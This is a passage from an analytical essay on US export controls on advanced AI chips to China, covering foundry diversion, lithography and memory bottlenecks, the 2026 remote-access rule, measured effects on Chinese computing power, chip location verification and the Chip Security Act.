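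Some of that stock came from TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the main components of Huawei's AI chips for customers that concealed the real buyer. The United States had anticipated part of this problem in October 2023, when it blacklisted two other Chinese chip designers and required foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, to get a licence before supplying them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

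Buyers can get around a list of names by using a different name, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made foundries and packaging companies check who had designed a chip. An advanced chip is presumed to be controlled until someone shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule reduces the number of ways to rebut that presumption.

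Huawei's 910C has about four-fifths of the rated computing speed of Nvidia's H200. Tang and Tran think the H200 keeps an advantage in software, linking many chips together and energy efficiency, though the gap narrows where engineers tune everything to Huawei's hardware. But the H200 is itself two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

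Lithography is one of two inputs that limit how many chips China can make. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes its advanced chips with older ones, which takes more steps and spoils more of the output. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that produced the light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

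The other input is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. In December 2024, BIS extended export controls to this memory (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*) and blacklisted 140 more organisations (Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024)). Chinese companies had stockpiled foreign memory beforehand. Chinese memory makers are some years behind South Korean ones, so a shortage of memory could limit China's output of AI chips even if SMIC's factories improve.

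These limits are the strongest evidence that chips differ from centrifuges. China has more engineers, money and industry than any country that tried to enrich uranium against the suppliers' wishes, yet after four years of controls it still cannot make the machine it most needs. A country with a fraction of China's resources would therefore have no chance of making it.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import the best chips can rent time on them in another country, such as Malaysia. It sends its data and receives a trained model over the internet. Uranium enrichment has no close equivalent, because a customer who pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium still has to take delivery of it, and the exporting government can stop the shipment.

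Until November 2026, American rules only partly covered remote access to chips through the cloud. The H200 licences required buyers to disclose remote users, and the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to remove doubt about the government's authority over cloud services. In February, Tang and Tran described the cloud as the "path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy chips directly.

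The new limit for a data centre is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 or H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives much the same figure, about 750, from TechCrunch.

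That limit is low for a company competing at the frontier, because the 10²⁶ run would need the full allowance of more than 40 data centres at once. But it still allows serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, which impressed American developers at the end of 2024, took 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. The same run would take about five months on 750 chips.

BIS expected companies to split their work between sites, so it counts data centres that pool their resources as one. It is harder to catch a customer who splits work between separate providers under different names. Some experts Tang and Tran consulted pointed out that if a customer can divide a job among ten clusters, the threshold has to be about ten times lower to catch the job. Providers would then have to watch many more ordinary customers.

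The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. A foreign data centre that starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit needs an American licence, even if it had no plans to do so when it bought the chips (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. An exporter must obtain proof that the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and BIS will interpret a refusal by the centre unfavourably.

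One large exemption covers systems that only recommend products or content, which includes much of what shopping and social media companies do. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) questions the government's claim that some earlier rentals were illegal, so a legal dispute seems likely.

It is too early to say what the rule has achieved. The investment bank Jefferies thought it could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Both could be right, in which case the rule will have served its purpose, because a good deal of computing power will go to Chinese companies' competitors instead.

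### What the controls have measurably done

The most direct measure of the controls' effect is how much computing power China has. Researchers associated with the institute Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75% of the combined performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15%. Their data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese companies had become more secretive about their hardware. The researchers also counted machines by location, so a cluster in Malaysia with only Chinese customers counts as Malaysian.

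China would probably have had a smaller share than the United States even without controls, because American technology companies spend far more on data centres. The 15% figure alone is therefore weak evidence of how much the controls reduced China's share.

Developers' own statements are better evidence that they wanted more chips than they could get. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to using less computation in training. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could devote far more to research.

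Companies' statements about their chip supply can be self-serving. Tencent told investors in 2025 that it had enough chips for training, which may have been meant to reassure shareholders, though it had also built up a large stock. Companies that complain of a shortage may be excusing a weaker model. DeepSeek's admission is more convincing than most because it appeared in a technical report and concerned a specific weakness.

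The most frequently quoted measure is the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Supporters of the controls can argue that this lead would have vanished without them, while critics can argue that seven months is too small a lead after four years of restrictions.

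The gap cannot settle that argument, because it depends on much besides chips. Chinese laboratories can study published research, train on the outputs of American models and use better algorithms. They trained some of their best-known models, including DeepSeek's V3, on chips that the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell them. V3 therefore shows what a badly drawn limit allows more clearly than it shows that a well-drawn one fails. Companies also choose when to release a model, and an American laboratory may be using a much better one internally.

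Comparing the best models also ignores how many copies each country can run. This matters because, as Ball points out, supporters of the controls now hope mainly to limit the spread of AI through China's economy, and a chip shortage would show up there first. Lin's remark about customers taking most of the chips is a small piece of evidence that a shortage has already shown up there.

### Checking where the chips are

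Nuclear suppliers can rely on inspectors after a sale, but chip exporters have had almost nothing comparable. The proposal closest to adoption is location verification. In one version, a trusted computer sends a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two thousandths of a second proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the computer.

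In practice, networks add delays, and Tang and Tran report that early versions can locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles. That is too coarse to tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen but precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, which matters more. They add that Nvidia has written software that can report which country a chip is in, apparently only for its Blackwell generation and later.

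The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has not confirmed this and put nothing in writing, but Foster is a physicist and had been discussing the technical details with the company.

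The bill would let Commerce choose inspections or other security measures instead of electronic checks, and would give it up to a year after the bill became law to impose the first requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler could prepare for them, whereas nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the bill's text does leave room for predictable inspections.

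The bill was still pending on 3 December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China. That day, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The head of one advocacy group that favours the measures estimated an up to 65% chance that at least a couple would pass (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

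Even a perfect location check would do only part of what nuclear safeguards do, because it would show whether a chip is in the right country but not who is using it. A chip in Malaysia used entirely by a banned customer would pass. The results would also go to the supplier or its government, with no international body to verify them, which gives buyers who distrust the United States a reason to object.

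### Whether the controls built up China's chip industry

Critics say the controls created the competitor they were meant to hold back. A Townhall article compares them with a law its author voted for in 1998. That law put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles and encouraged foreign companies to market satellites without American parts. Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes a similar argument about Huawei, which he says gets a protected home market whenever Nvidia has to leave China.

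The opposing view is that China would have pursued self-sufficiency in chips even without the controls. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal the following year. Huawei launched its first large AI chip in 2019, three years before the October 2022 rule, although the United States had already sanctioned the company by then.

Beijing's response when the United States relaxed the rules supports the second view, because a government that only wanted chips would have let companies buy them freely. Instead, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025 and held up purchases of the H200 in 2026, at times reportedly making buyers take Chinese chips as well. Tang and Tran conclude that permission to buy the H200 did not appear to change China's push for its own technology.

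By 2025, Washington had spent three years banning, permitting and again banning chip sales to China. Beijing's caution about Nvidia's chips may be partly a result of these controls, but nobody can observe how it would have treated Nvidia without them. Chinese companies evidently still preferred Nvidia's chips, since they ordered far more than their government would let in. Without the controls, many would probably have kept buying from Nvidia, and Huawei would have had fewer customers to help it improve its software.

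The restrictions on chips and on equipment push in different directions, though critics usually treat them as one policy. Refusing to sell chips to China gives Chinese designers customers, which very likely sped up their progress. Refusing to sell lithography machines and memory limits what those designers can have made. Since 2022, demand for Chinese chips has grown rapidly and factories have struggled to meet it, which fits this account fairly well. If the critics are right about the effect of the chip restrictions, the equipment controls matter more, and these depend on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.
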